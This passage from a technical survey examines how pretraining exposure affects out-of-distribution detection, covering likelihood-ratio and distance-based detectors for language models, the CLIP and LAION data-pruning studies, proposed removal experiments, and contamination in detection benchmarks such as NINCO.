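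Using raw likelihood amounts to assuming that $p_{\text{out}}$ is the same for every string of characters. Almost all such strings are gibberish, whereas customers who wander off topic still write ordinary sentences. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that OOD text follows the distribution of human language in general, and they use the pretrained base model to estimate it. They divide the base probability by the fine-tuned one, which gives OOD text a high score. With the ratio inverted, so that a high score means ID, and with logarithms taken, the score is

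$$S_{\text{LR}}(x) = \log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

This measures how much fine-tuning raised the probability of the text. Length and general predictability affect both terms, so much of their effect cancels.

The table applies the score to five messages, with invented log-likelihoods.

| Message | Tokens | Fine-tuned | Base | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please move £200 from savings to my current account on Friday" (ID) | 15 | −30 | −45 | +15 |
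| "Check my balance" (ID) | 4 | −8 | −14 | +6 |
| "Is ibuprofen safe with alcohol?" (OOD) | 8 | −26 | −24 | −2 |
| "Happy birthday to you" (OOD) | 4 | −6 | −4 | −2 |
| "Fr33 ca$h n0w" (OOD) | 10 | −64 | −72 | +8 |

A detector based on the fine-tuned likelihood needs a threshold of −30 or lower to accept both banking requests, but it then also accepts the ibuprofen question and the birthday greeting. Dividing the score by the number of tokens gives both banking requests −2 and the ibuprofen question −3.25, so a threshold can separate them, but the greeting scores −1.5 and is still accepted. The likelihood ratio with a threshold of +6 accepts both banking requests and flags the question and the greeting.

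### When the base model does not cover the outlier

The last message in the table violates the method's central assumption that the base model assigns OOD text a reasonably high probability. Garbled spam is not ordinary language, so both models assign it very low probabilities, whose ratio depends on incidental details. Here, fine-tuning on banking questions has made digits and currency signs more likely, so the ratio test accepts the spam, although raw likelihood would have flagged it.

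Zhang and colleagues got a similar result when they tested the method on four spam collections. They treated legitimate messages as ID and fine-tuned Llama 2 only on those. In a second version, they also replaced the ordinary base model with one fine-tuned on spam. The table gives AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Collection | Raw likelihood | Ratio, ordinary base | Ratio, base fine-tuned on spam |
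|---|---|---|---|
| SMS | 96.0% | 86.6% | 100.0% |
| SpamAssassin | 96.4% | 96.0% | 99.8% |
| Enron | 72.1% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| LingSpam | 55.2% | 96.7% | 99.8% |

The ratio did much better than raw likelihood on Enron and LingSpam but worse on SMS. On SpamAssassin the AUROCs were almost equal, but the ratio's FPR95 was 29.6%, compared with 9.6% for raw likelihood. Zhang and colleagues point out that SMS spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters, and that SpamAssassin messages contain technical email headers. Neither looks like the natural language the method assumes. With the larger, 13-billion-parameter base model, the ratio's AUROC on SMS fell to 81.0%.

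The last column is close to an experiment on exposure. Training the base model on spam gave it the coverage it lacked, and detection improved on all four collections. However, only the model in the denominator learned from spam. When exposure happens during ordinary pretraining, the fine-tuned model starts from the exposed base model's weights, so exposure affects both terms of the score. The second version also needs examples of the outliers, so it is closer to a conventional spam filter than to an OOD detector.

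### Results on ordinary text

The ratio had an AUROC of at least 99.5% on each of six far-OOD sets with 20 Newsgroups as the ID set, for both sizes of Llama 2 and for Mistral-7B. Shaheen and Mendelson later repeated four of these tests with Gemma 2, a newer family of models, and also measured AUROCs above 99%.

These datasets are old and public, so pretraining may well have included them, but how this affected the results is unclear. If the base model had memorised a film review, it would assign the review a high probability, which would lower the review's score and make it easier to flag. But the fine-tuned model might retain the same review, which could cancel the effect. Memorised newsgroup posts could make detection harder, because fine-tuning would have less room to raise their probability.

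Near-OOD text is a harder test. ROSTD, SNIPS and CLINC150 consist of short requests to digital assistants. In SNIPS, for example, requests to play music are ID, while weather questions and restaurant bookings are OOD. AGNews contains news stories on four topics, and each topic in turn serves as the ID class. The table gives AUROC for the likelihood ratio in every results column except the first.

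| Dataset | Llama 2 7B, raw likelihood | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 96.0% | 99.4% | 97.3% | 95.5% |
| SNIPS | 91.2% | 99.3% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| CLINC150 | 82.1% | 91.7% | 86.6% | 84.9% |
| AGNews | – | – | 73–82% | 73–79% |

Zhang and colleagues found that the ratio outperformed raw likelihood on all three datasets they used, but their notation suggests that they computed raw likelihood with the base model. If so, part of the gain may come from fine-tuning rather than dividing by the base probability. On CLINC150, a Mahalanobis detector that also used the labels of the 150 ID classes reached 98.2%, so those labels contain useful information that the ratio does not capture.

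Results on AGNews show that wide coverage in pretraining is not enough for accurate detection. Gemma 2's pretraining data surely included plenty of business, sports and technology news, yet the ratio ranked about a fifth to a quarter of ID-OOD pairs wrongly. Some of these errors may be unavoidable because the topics overlap. Shaheen and Mendelson found stories about Intel's profits labeled as technology and stories about new software labeled as business.

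Shaheen and Mendelson's own detector did better on the same stories, so overlap cannot explain all the errors. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a language model's internal activations into a small number of active features, many of which people can label. One feature, for example, responds to terms about acquisitions and financial transactions. The detector learns which features usually follow one another from layer to layer when the model processes ID text, and it flags unusual sequences. Its AUROC on AGNews was 88% to 98% with the smaller Gemma model. On CLINC150 its AUROC was 73.9%, lower than the ratio's. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to features too coarse to separate 150 narrow classes.

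The ratio is also less reliable on single questions, which contain few tokens and therefore little evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, with mathematics problems as ID and general yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset as OOD. The ratio computed on the question alone had an AUROC of 13.0%. A lack of evidence would give an AUROC near 50%, so something else must also have caused the ratio to usually rank ID and OOD questions in the wrong order.

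Zhang and colleagues let the model answer first and then scored the answer, because specialised models often respond strangely to questions outside their field. Asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, MetaMath calculated the percentage of states that have them. Scoring the probability of the answer given the question raised the AUROC to 75.1%. But with a legal model, this version had an AUROC of 13.1% on the same OOD questions, while the ratio for the answer alone reached 88.8%. Zhang and colleagues describe the answer-only ratio as consistently best, yet it reached only 61.4% for MetaMath. A developer would need to test the versions on the specific model being used.

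### Distances in RoBERTa and LLaMA features

Two studies from 2023 instead measured distances between feature vectors, as nearest-neighbour detectors do for images. In *Is Fine-Tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li used features from RoBERTa, a 2019 model trained to fill in missing words, and could detect a change of domain almost perfectly without fine-tuning. In the results that Zhang and colleagues reproduce from the study, the AUROC with 20 Newsgroups as ID was never below 99.0%. Fine-tuning improved classification but gradually made detection worse.

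Liu and colleagues tested whether this also held for LLaMA, a family of much larger models trained to predict the next token. They measured the cosine distance between the feature vector of a sentence's last token and those of ID examples. For the near-OOD tests, they used the banking and travel questions in CLINC150, treating half the classes in each domain as ID and the other half as OOD. Each cell in the last two columns gives AUROC, then FPR95.

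| Model | 20 Newsgroups, far-OOD AUROC | Banking, near-OOD | Travel, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, frozen | 99.8% | 89.1% / 58.7% | 88.7% / 73.8% |
| LLaMA 13B, frozen | 99.3% | 90.3% / 51.4% | 92.2% / 73.0% |
| LLaMA 30B, frozen | 99.5% | 91.0% / 42.4% | 92.8% / 52.3% |
| LLaMA 65B, frozen | 99.9% | 95.6% / 20.0% | 97.6% / 7.6% |
| LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned | 99.3% | 96.4% / 14.7% | 97.8% / 4.9% |

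All the frozen models detected far-OOD text almost perfectly, but near-OOD detection improved with size. After fine-tuning, the smallest model slightly outperformed the frozen 65-billion-parameter one. The study varied model size without separately varying what pretraining covered, so it cannot show whether exposure contributed to the improvement.

The method of fine-tuning also affected detection. Liu and colleagues trained LLaMA to write out the name of the correct class, which is close to its original task of predicting the next token. When they instead replaced the output layer with a conventional classifier, the model overfitted more and detection was worse, much as Uppaal and colleagues had found with RoBERTa. Even after fine-tuning, LLaMA had difficulty with some near-OOD questions and could confuse one about the balance on a customer's bills with one about the balance in a bank account.

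Liu and colleagues explain the success of cosine distance by the geometry of the feature vectors. They measured how far the vectors $z_1, \dots, z_n$ of n sentences point in the same direction:

$$\text{anisotropy} = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\left|\sum_i \sum_{j\neq i} \cos(z_i,z_j)\right|$$

A value near 1 means that the vectors all lie in a narrow cone, and a value near 0 means that they point in many directions. On CLINC150, RoBERTa's value was 0.999 and LLaMA 7B's was 0.473. In a narrow cone, a banking question and a medical question have almost the same direction, so cosine distance barely separates them.

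This can only be part of the explanation. Frozen RoBERTa and frozen LLaMA 7B both had an AUROC of 99.8% with cosine distance on 20 Newsgroups. A narrow cone does not lower AUROC if ID sentences are still slightly closer to one another than to the outliers. RoBERTa had a lower AUROC when SST-2 was the ID data, 91.9% against LLaMA's 99.0%. But the two models also differ in size, training data and training task, and any of these could explain the gap.

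### Later work and the training cutoff

Research since 2023 has extended detection to tasks without a fixed list of classes. *AP-OOD* uses information from individual tokens instead of a single vector per text, and improves detection for summarisation and translation. The 2026 survey by Yang and colleagues mentions detectors that use LoRA weights. Together with the Gemma results, this work suggests that far-OOD detection is close to solved on the standard text datasets, while how well near-OOD detection works still depends on the task and the detector.

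In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) treat the detection of harmful text as OOD detection. They use about 40,000 harmless prompts as ID data and flag any text that lies too far from them in the features of three text encoders. They criticise likelihood ratios for requiring two large models and for assuming that the base model covers every anomaly. On OffensEval, a set of offensive posts, their detector wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts when it caught 95% of the harmful texts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method.

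The safe prompts were mostly instructions to a chatbot, while the OffensEval texts came from social media, so the detector may have learned to recognise style as well as harm. Ganguly and colleagues argue that attacks on language models must differ from natural language, but a harmful request can be written in plain English, and pretraining data may contain many sentences like it.

None of this work isolates the effect of pretraining exposure, and no study appears to compare OOD detectors on text from before and after a model's cutoff while keeping topic and style the same. One of the closest studies, *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), trained small classifiers on the internal activations of six models to recognise facts that had changed since training. The classifiers' scores crossed the decision boundary only near each model's cutoff. However, these classifiers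 detect outdated answers rather than unfamiliar text, because a question about who runs a company reads the same before and after its chief executive changes.

*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) examines how the training cutoff affects measurements that economists make with language models. It cites earlier evidence that models predict text less well the longer after their training period it was written. In a likelihood-ratio detector, the base model would therefore assign recent outliers a lower probability, which could make them harder to flag. The fine-tuned model would probably assign them a lower probability too, so the net effect on the score is uncertain.

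The same paper describes StoriesLM, a series of models that would allow a direct test. The first version is trained on news from 1900, and each later version continues training on the following year's news. Researchers could fine-tune the 1910 and 1911 versions on the same task and compare how well a distance-based detector flags off-topic articles from 1911, which only the 1911 version has seen. Repeating the comparison with articles from 1912, which neither version has seen, would show how much of any difference comes simply from an extra year of training.

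## Curating training data so that test inputs are unseen

The StoriesLM comparison would use dates to keep articles out of a model's training data. A more general method is to remove chosen content from a corpus, pretrain a model on the rest, and compare it with a model pretrained on the full corpus. For example, to learn whether pretraining on images of apples changes how well a detector flags them, researchers would delete those images and pretrain again. This would also shrink the corpus, so they would need another model pretrained on a corpus with the same number of images removed at random.

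The two main studies that have curated web data this way measure classification, not OOD detection. They test whether CLIP can still classify the object in a sketch after researchers have removed sketches from its training data. A sketch of a dog is a covariate shift, so it is still ID for a task with a dog class. The studies' methods for finding and removing content also apply to detection, as does their evidence on how much researchers must remove before a model's behaviour changes. Their accuracy figures do not show how well detection would work, because a detector might flag a sketch that the model misclassifies or accept it under the wrong label.

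### Removing the closest matches

ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of ImageNet's classes and tests whether models trained on photographs recognise them. It is a less demanding test for CLIP, whose web data includes many drawings. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, asked whether CLIP does well on such tests mainly because it trained on very similar images. They pruned LAION until its closest match to each test image was no closer than ImageNet's:

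1. **Deduplicate.** They removed copies and near-copies within LAION-400M. This left 199.8 million images, called LAION-200M, and barely changed the accuracy of a CLIP model trained on them.
2. **Set a cut-off for each test image.** Using the features of an existing CLIP model, they measured the cosine similarity s between each test image $t_i$ and its nearest neighbour in ImageNet's training set.
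3. **Prune.** They deleted a LAION image x if, for any test image,

$$s(t_i, x) > \max_{z \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t_i, z)$$

4. **Retrain.** They added ImageNet's training images to the corpus, so that the closest matches were equal, and trained a small CLIP model (ViT-B/32) from scratch.

Suppose the test image is a sketch of a cat, and the most similar ImageNet training image has a similarity of 0.60 to it. Curation would remove a copy of the sketch at 0.98 and another cat sketch at 0.75, because both exceed 0.60. It would keep a looser cat drawing at 0.58 and a sketch of a dog at 0.50, unless they were too similar to another test image.

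The table gives zero-shot accuracy on six test sets before and after pruning. ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected version of the validation set, ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because they are difficult, ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions.

| Test set | Images removed for this set | Unpruned | Pruned for this set | Pruned for all six |
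|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 377,340 | 68.66% | 68.62% | 68.05% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 274,325 | 59.70% | 59.84% | 58.61% |
| ImageNet-A | 138,852 | 23.33% | 22.99% | 22.15% |
| ObjectNet | 266,025 | 43.99% | 43.73% | 44.39% |
| ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 72.90% | 69.48% | 67.88% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 50.21% | 44.78% | 44.12% |

Pruning for all six sets removed 12.4 million images and left about 187.5 million from LAION. Accuracy fell by about six points on ImageNet-Sketch and five on ImageNet-R, and by little or nothing on the other sets. The pattern was the same without the added ImageNet images.

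Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that training images very similar to the test images explain only a small part of CLIP's performance. Among models trained on ImageNet alone, accuracy on sketches rises predictably with accuracy on ordinary photographs. They pruned CLIP's training data for ImageNet-Sketch, and the resulting model classified 44.78% of the sketches correctly, whereas the ImageNet trend predicts about 14% for a model with the same validation accuracy.

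The study also shows why a correlation between exposure and accuracy can mislead. Before pruning, CLIP correctly classified 69% of the sketches that had a near-copy in the training data but only 35% of those with no close match. Removing the closest matches lowered overall accuracy by far less than this 34-point gap might suggest. The drop and the gap are not directly comparable, because many sketches never had a near-copy to remove. However, sketches that people copy often may also be easier to recognise.

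Larger removals had larger effects. The team deleted 50, 100 or 150 million images, starting with those most similar to the test set, and accuracy fell much faster than when it deleted the same number at random. Deleting the 100 million least similar images did not reduce accuracy. Removing the ImageNet-like images sometimes raised accuracy on handwritten digits and house numbers, so the damage was specific to tests that resembled the deleted images. This counts against the explanation that ImageNet-like images are simply better training material.

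The main pruning method also left the corpora with different numbers of images fairly close to the test images, because it matched only each test image's nearest neighbour. After pruning removed the best matches for each ImageNet-Sketch image, LAION still had 8.9 million images with a similarity of more than 90% of a cut-off, compared with about 131,000 in ImageNet's training set.

### Removing a whole style

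The same team considered removing every sketch but decided against it, partly because the boundary was unclear. A tattoo, for example, is a drawing that usually appears in a photograph. In a later study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, an overlapping team (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) dealt with this by sorting images into three groups. Natural images preserve fine texture, as photographs do. Renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, have flat or simplified texture. Ambiguous images mix the two or fit neither, and tattoos on visible skin usually belong in this group.

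One annotator labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M, plus 1,000 from each of 12 test sets. Two others relabelled 3,000 of the LAION images, and the majority label matched the original for 93% of them. The team started from a CLIP model and trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images to sort the rest of LAION.

The team wanted clean groups more than complete ones, so it set the classifiers' thresholds at 98% precision on validation images, meaning that 98% of the images assigned to a group belonged there. At that threshold, the chosen classifiers found only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions. Applied to LAION-200M, they produced two datasets:

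- **LAION-Natural**, with about 57 million natural images
- **LAION-Rendition**, with about 16 million renditions

The remaining 64% of LAION-200M went into neither subset. The test sets also needed cleaning. In a sample of 1,000 images from one test set of paintings, 101 were natural and 104 were ambiguous.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues then trained the same small CLIP architecture on several corpora of about 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets, five of natural images and seven of renditions.

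| Training corpus | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |
| Random part of LAION-200M | 36.99% | 39.58% |

The model trained without renditions correctly named fewer than half as many renditions as the model trained on a random part of LAION, though its accuracy on natural images was slightly higher. The ratio of the two models' accuracies on renditions stayed roughly the same for corpora of 4 million to 57 million images. The study concludes that CLIP's success on renditions comes largely from training on other renditions, and that its ability to generalise from photographs to drawings has been overestimated.

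The random corpus controls for size, but it differs from LAION-Natural in containing many ambiguous images as well as renditions. The second and third rows show that swapping renditions into LAION-Natural restored the lost accuracy without adding any of the ambiguous images that the classifiers had set aside. The comparison does not control for which objects each corpus shows. The renditions may cover some test classes better than the photographs they replaced, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points, because results on natural images were similar.

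The model did learn something about drawings from photographs. Its accuracy of 17.81% is far above chance for test sets with hundreds of classes. In a further experiment, models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on them.

### How the two findings fit together

The first study suggests that exposure explains little of CLIP's performance, and the second that it explains a lot. They reached different conclusions because they removed different images. Pruning removed the images closest to the test images in both content and style. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues ran their classifiers on the corpus pruned for all six test sets and found that at least 6.4% of it, about 12 million images, still consisted of renditions. LAION-200M had about 16 million by the same measure, so pruning left roughly three-quarters of them.

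A model trained on the pruned corpus could therefore still learn what sketches look like in general. The first study removed near-duplicates and other close matches, while the second removed the whole style. CLIP evidently needs exposure to the style much more than to any particular sketch.

Neither study tested the case in between, where a model trains on photographs of dogs and on sketches of everything except dogs. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues raise this as an open question. If CLIP could then recognise a sketched dog, it would be combining what it had learned about dogs with what it had learned about sketches.

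These results suggest that deleting copies of the test outliers from the pretraining data would not make a backbone unfamiliar with them. For the wildflower photograph from iNaturalist, researchers would have to remove all photographs of the species, and perhaps close-ups of other wild plants too. The results do not show whether removing those images would make the wildflower easier or harder to detect as an outlier.

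### An experiment for detection

No published study appears to have made the full comparison for OOD detection. *OpenPatch* (2023), which presents a detector for three-dimensional objects, comes closest. It repeats the pretraining after removing every class that matches, or is related in meaning to, a class in the ID examples or the test set. Detection became slightly worse. The paper attributes most of the drop to the smaller pretraining set. Removing the same amount of data at random could have tested that explanation. The removal also included ID classes, so detection may have worsened because the backbone had learned less about the ID objects.

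Researchers can avoid retraining by choosing test classes that are absent from the pretraining data. *CONCLAD* (2024), which presents a method for detecting new classes, did this with a backbone pretrained on ImageNet-1K. Its test data included 50 ImageNet-21K classes that are not in ImageNet-1K, with 500 images each. These outliers are unexposed at the class level, but there are no results for the same classes after exposure. Comparing them with different classes that were exposed would bring back the differences in difficulty that complicated the NINCO comparison in *In or Out?*.

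*Fi-ImageNet-1k* compared seven matched pairs of existing models, with one model in each pair pretrained on ImageNet-21K and the other on ImageNet-1K. The ImageNet-21K model had the lower FPR95 in every pair, by 4.7 points on average, using the best of 21 detectors for each model. Exposure to the outliers may not be the only cause because, as in the earlier comparisons, the two datasets differ in more than their coverage of the outliers.

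An experiment that isolated exposure would take five steps:

1. **Choose the outliers.** Draw a set of classes at random from those in the corpus that do not belong to the ID task.
2. **Build two corpora.** Remove all images of these classes from one copy of the corpus. From the other, remove the same number of images at random, leaving the outlier classes in place.
3. **Pretrain.** Train the same architecture with the same settings on both, and repeat with several random seeds to see how much results vary by chance.
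4. **Adapt.** Fit each backbone to the same ID data in the same way.
5. **Detect.** Test both on new images of the outlier classes with several detectors.

For each detector d, the effect of exposure is then

$$\Delta_d = \text{AUROC}_d(\text{random removal}) - \text{AUROC}_d(\text{class removal})$$

Δ is positive if exposure helped detection and negative if it hurt. If Claim A is right about softmax detectors on self-supervised backbones, their Δ should be negative. If the second premise of Claim B is right, Δ should be positive for detectors that can use the extra features.

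Using several detectors matters because exposure may affect them in opposite ways. Researchers could also compute AUROC separately for ID images that the network classifies correctly and incorrectly, as *One Model, Many Behaviors* does. The two values would help show whether removing the outlier classes affected detection only by changing ID accuracy.

This design could test Miyai and colleagues' explanation directly. Their ImageNet-30 outliers come from 30 of ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes, so removing those classes would delete only about 38,000 of 1.28 million training images. Researchers could pretrain a supervised ResNet-50 and a MoCo v2 ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K with and without those classes. If the MoCo v2 model pretrained without them still detected these outliers no better than chance with CIFAR-100 as the task, exposure to the classes could not be the cause.

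The experiment could also remove content in stages, first near-duplicates, then the outlier's class, then related classes. If the outlier were a dog, the last stage would remove wolves and foxes. A change that appeared only at that stage would suggest that the useful or harmful features came from the wider group of animals rather than from dogs. Each stage removes more images than the one before, so each would need its own random control.

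### Cheaper designs from language-model research

Two 2026 studies of language models add exposure instead of removing it. They measure its effect on benchmark scores rather than on OOD detection, but their designs could reduce the resources needed for a detection experiment.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) uses 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task offers four possible values, and only a private list shows which one is correct, so a model that has not seen the list can only guess. Singh adapted two copies of a language model with LoRA, giving one copy the answers to half of the tasks and the other copy the remaining answers. Each task was therefore exposed for only one copy.

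Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points across two models and two programming languages, and by a similar 3.2 to 10.3 points when the tasks were reworded. Learning an arbitrary answer is very different from learning what an apple looks like, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about detection, and the crossed design is more useful.

For detection, researchers could split new outlier classes into two groups, G and H, and continue pretraining one copy of an open backbone on each group. The AUROC values below are invented.

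| Outliers | Backbone trained on G | Backbone trained on H | Exposed minus unexposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group G | 86% | 80% | +6 |
| Group H | 88% | 90% | +2 |

The average effect of exposure is four points. If the first backbone happens to be two points better on all outliers, that advantage raises the result for group G and lowers it for group H by the same amount, so it cancels in the average. Comparing the two groups on the second backbone alone would give an apparent benefit of ten points, most of which comes from group H being easier.

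This design avoids pretraining from scratch, but it tests only late, concentrated exposure. Singh repeated each record 32 times and cautions that the results do not estimate the effect of ordinary web contamination. Singh also trained only one adapter for each half of the tasks in each setting, so the published intervals do not cover variation between training runs. If the design were used for detection, the open backbone might already have seen both groups, and the experiment would then measure only the effect of more exposure. To avoid this, the outliers would have to be new objects, such as the factory's bracket, or synthetic ones.

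The second design inserts the test material during pretraining. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers deliberately add some test questions at known rates. Developers can then see how the model behaves on questions it has certainly trained on and use this to correct scores on the rest. One of their estimators replaces each result with a weighted average:

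$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[p_i q_i + (1-p_i)\,y_i\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the model answered question i correctly and 0 if not, $p_i$ is the estimated probability that the question was in the training data, and $q_i$ is the estimated probability that a clean model would have answered it correctly. If the model answered correctly but $p_i$ is 0.9 and $q_i$ is 0.4, the question counts as 0.46 instead of 1.

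Wei and colleagues tested this with Hubble, a set of paired language models. One model in each pair trained on ordinary text, and the other on the same text plus test questions repeated up to 256 times each. In their simulations, 30% of each test set came from the inserted questions. With 64 or 256 copies of each question, the typical error in the MMLU score fell from 13.1 points to 1.8. With one copy, it rose slightly, from 1.8 to 2.3. As few as ten inserted questions were enough to set the scale for $p_i$, but estimating $q_i$ took several hundred.

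The correction would be hard to transfer to OOD detection because it would require estimating the detection score each outlier would have had without exposure. It also works poorly for questions that appear only once, and many web photographs probably appear only once. The tests covered only exact copies.

Random insertion is easier to adapt. Researchers could collect 200 rare classes, add a random 100 of them to the pretraining data, and compare detection on the two groups after a single training run. With enough classes, random assignment would make the groups similar in difficulty. If AUROC varied between classes with a standard deviation of ten points, the difference between two groups of 100 would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. With NINCO's nine unexposed and 55 exposed classes, the standard error would be about 3.6 points.

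One run could serve several such experiments. Wei and colleagues cite Bordt and Pawelczyk (2026) as evidence that insertions need not noticeably harm the model. However, an inserted class can also teach features that help with the classes left out. Adding one rare beetle might make another easier to detect, which would narrow the gap between inserted and omitted classes and hide part of the benefit of exposure. Wei and colleagues treat such effects as ordinary generalisation that needs no correction. Researchers studying detection want to measure these effects too, so a few full removal experiments would still be necessary.

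### Costs and limits of removal

The LAION-Natural project trained about 28 small CLIP models, using around 8,000 hours on A100 processors and 18 terabytes of storage. With the same average processor time per model, training 12 models to cover two corpora, two pretraining methods and three seeds would take about 3,400 hours. A well-funded laboratory could do this, but repeating it for the largest backbones would take far more compute. The project's results were stable between 4 million and 57 million images, which gives some reason to trust smaller experiments. However, those results concern the classification of renditions, and newer corpora contain billions of images.

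Filtering is harder because both LAION studies used CLIP features to decide what to remove. If CLIP represents a rare flower poorly, the search may miss it, and the supposedly unexposed model will train on it. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those from a larger CLIP model and found correlations between 0.80 and 0.93. This suggests that the choice of CLIP model makes little difference, but both models could miss the same images. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot guarantee they found every highly similar image. Searching with captions and a different kind of backbone, then checking a sample by hand, would give an estimate of how many remained.

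A stricter filter misses fewer unwanted images but also discards more of the corpus. LAION-Natural includes only images classified with high confidence, which meant discarding more than 70% of the corpus. Even in a labelled collection, a flower may appear in the background of a photograph labelled "garden". If researchers remove such photographs, they also remove fences, benches and other objects that might help the backbone recognise ID classes. The random control has the same number of images but does not lose the same objects. Researchers should therefore check that the two models have similar ID accuracy before attributing a change in detection to the missing flowers.

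Even if a filter removes every example of an outlier class, the model still learns features from related classes, such as wolves when the outlier is a dog. A removal experiment measures what the removed content adds to the rest of the corpus, so its result depends on what else the corpus contains. Removing apples from a small set of photographs may have a much larger effect than removing them from LAION.

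Removing data from pretraining is also a poor way to build a model for practical use. The model trained without renditions was almost useless for drawings, and deleting every likely outlier would deprive a model of knowledge it needs for other tasks. Holding a class out of fine-tuning is easier and does less damage, but it does not remove the backbone's exposure to that class during pretraining.

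When a corpus is closed, only the developer can remove or insert test material. Outsiders can train similar models on open data to learn whether exposure matters for a given pretraining method, but they cannot learn from this how much exposure changed a particular commercial model's detection results. Wei and colleagues suggest a compromise in which developers insert test material during training and then release that material, so that outside auditors can analyse the finished model without seeing the rest of its training data.

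## How detection benchmarks are contaminated and how they can be repaired

Most researchers cannot repeat a backbone's pretraining, so they judge detectors on public benchmarks. Benchmark scores can mislead for several reasons, only one of which involves the pretraining data. The table compares pretraining exposure with three faults in how researchers build or use a benchmark, with ImageNet-1K as the task.

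| Problem | Example | Apparent detection performance |
|---|---|---|
| ID objects in the OOD test set | An "ocean" photograph shows a seashore, which is an ID class | Too low |
| Tuning on the test outliers | A researcher keeps the setting that best detects the test photographs | Too high |
| A trained class labelled OOD | Goldfish count as OOD, but goldfish pictures stay in the fit set | Too low, sometimes below chance |
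| Pretraining exposure | The backbone has already seen the outlier's class | Too high or too low |

Researchers can remove the first three faults by changing the test set or the procedure. Exposure is harder to remove because it also depends on the model.

### ID objects in the OOD test set

*In or Out?* counts an image as OOD for ImageNet-1K only if it shows no object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background. It inspected 400 random images from each common test set and excluded unclear cases from the count. The second column below gives the share of images that contained an ID object. The other two columns estimate the scores of a perfect detector, which would accept every such image as ID.

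| Test set | Images with ID objects | FPR95 of a perfect detector | AUROC of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 57% | 70% |
| Species | 57.0% | 54% | 72% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 51% | 73% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 40% | 79% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24% | 87% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19% | 90% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5% | 98% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2% | 99% |

The estimates assume that the mislabelled images receive the same scores as ordinary ID images. If a share p of the test set is mislabelled, and F and A are the detector's FPR95 and AUROC on the true outliers, the reported values are

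$$\text{FPR95} = (1-p)F + 0.95p, \qquad \text{AUROC} = (1-p)A + 0.5p$$

Some of the mislabelled images come from whole classes that should not be in the test set, such as "hayfield" in Places, since hay is an ImageNet-1K class. Other mislabelled images belong to a genuine OOD class but also show an ID object, such as a picture of a table knife beside a plate. Checking class names can catch only the first kind.

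The errors also distort comparisons between detectors. Suppose two detectors have true FPR95s of 20% and 40%. On a set with as many ID images as Species, the formula predicts that their measured FPR95s would differ by less than nine points instead of 20. When the researchers removed the ID images from their Species sample, a vision transformer's FPR95 fell by 25.6 points with maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 points with Mahalanobis distance.

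A better model can score worse on a contaminated benchmark. In one OOD test picture, a flying fox hangs near some oranges, and "orange" is an ID class. The transformer recognised the oranges and accepted the picture as ID, which counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 was marked correct because it predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and so flagged the picture as OOD.

Contaminated test sets can mislead research on exposure because larger pretraining sets often produce models that are better at recognising background objects. For example, a test image of flying foxes may be labelled out-of-distribution even though it also contains oranges, an in-distribution class. A model could score worse for recognising the oranges, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that exposure to flying foxes during pretraining had made them harder to detect.

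### How NINCO avoids the problem

The same researchers built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") by hand. They argue that this work could not be automated, because a filter able to find every ID object in difficult images would already solve the problem the dataset is meant to pose.

They first chose candidate classes that were varied, difficult and outside ImageNet-1K, and they read the ID labels strictly. For example, one ImageNet class lists both "orangutan" and the scientific name of the Bornean species, so they ruled out pictures of Sumatran orangutans, which fit only the common name.

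They then looked at every image themselves, with a transformer's five most likely ID classes displayed beside it as a reminder. They discarded images that contained or might contain an ID object, and images in which the OOD object was missing, such as photographs of animal tracks. This left 5,879 images in 64 classes. Of these classes, 35 came from Species and the rest from seven other sources, including Food-101, Places and Flickr. They also published 2,715 cleaned images from the older test sets.

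NINCO includes 17 synthetic "unit tests" of 400 images each, including plain black, white and grey pictures. A broken or covered camera could produce such images, and any good detector should flag them. The researchers suggest counting a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of its images. They also suggest reporting the number of failures separately, because an average over many classes could hide a complete failure on black images.

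Detectors often failed these tests. Mahalanobis distance, a variant of it and ViM each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 models. With a ConvNeXt network, Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image, whether or not the network had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

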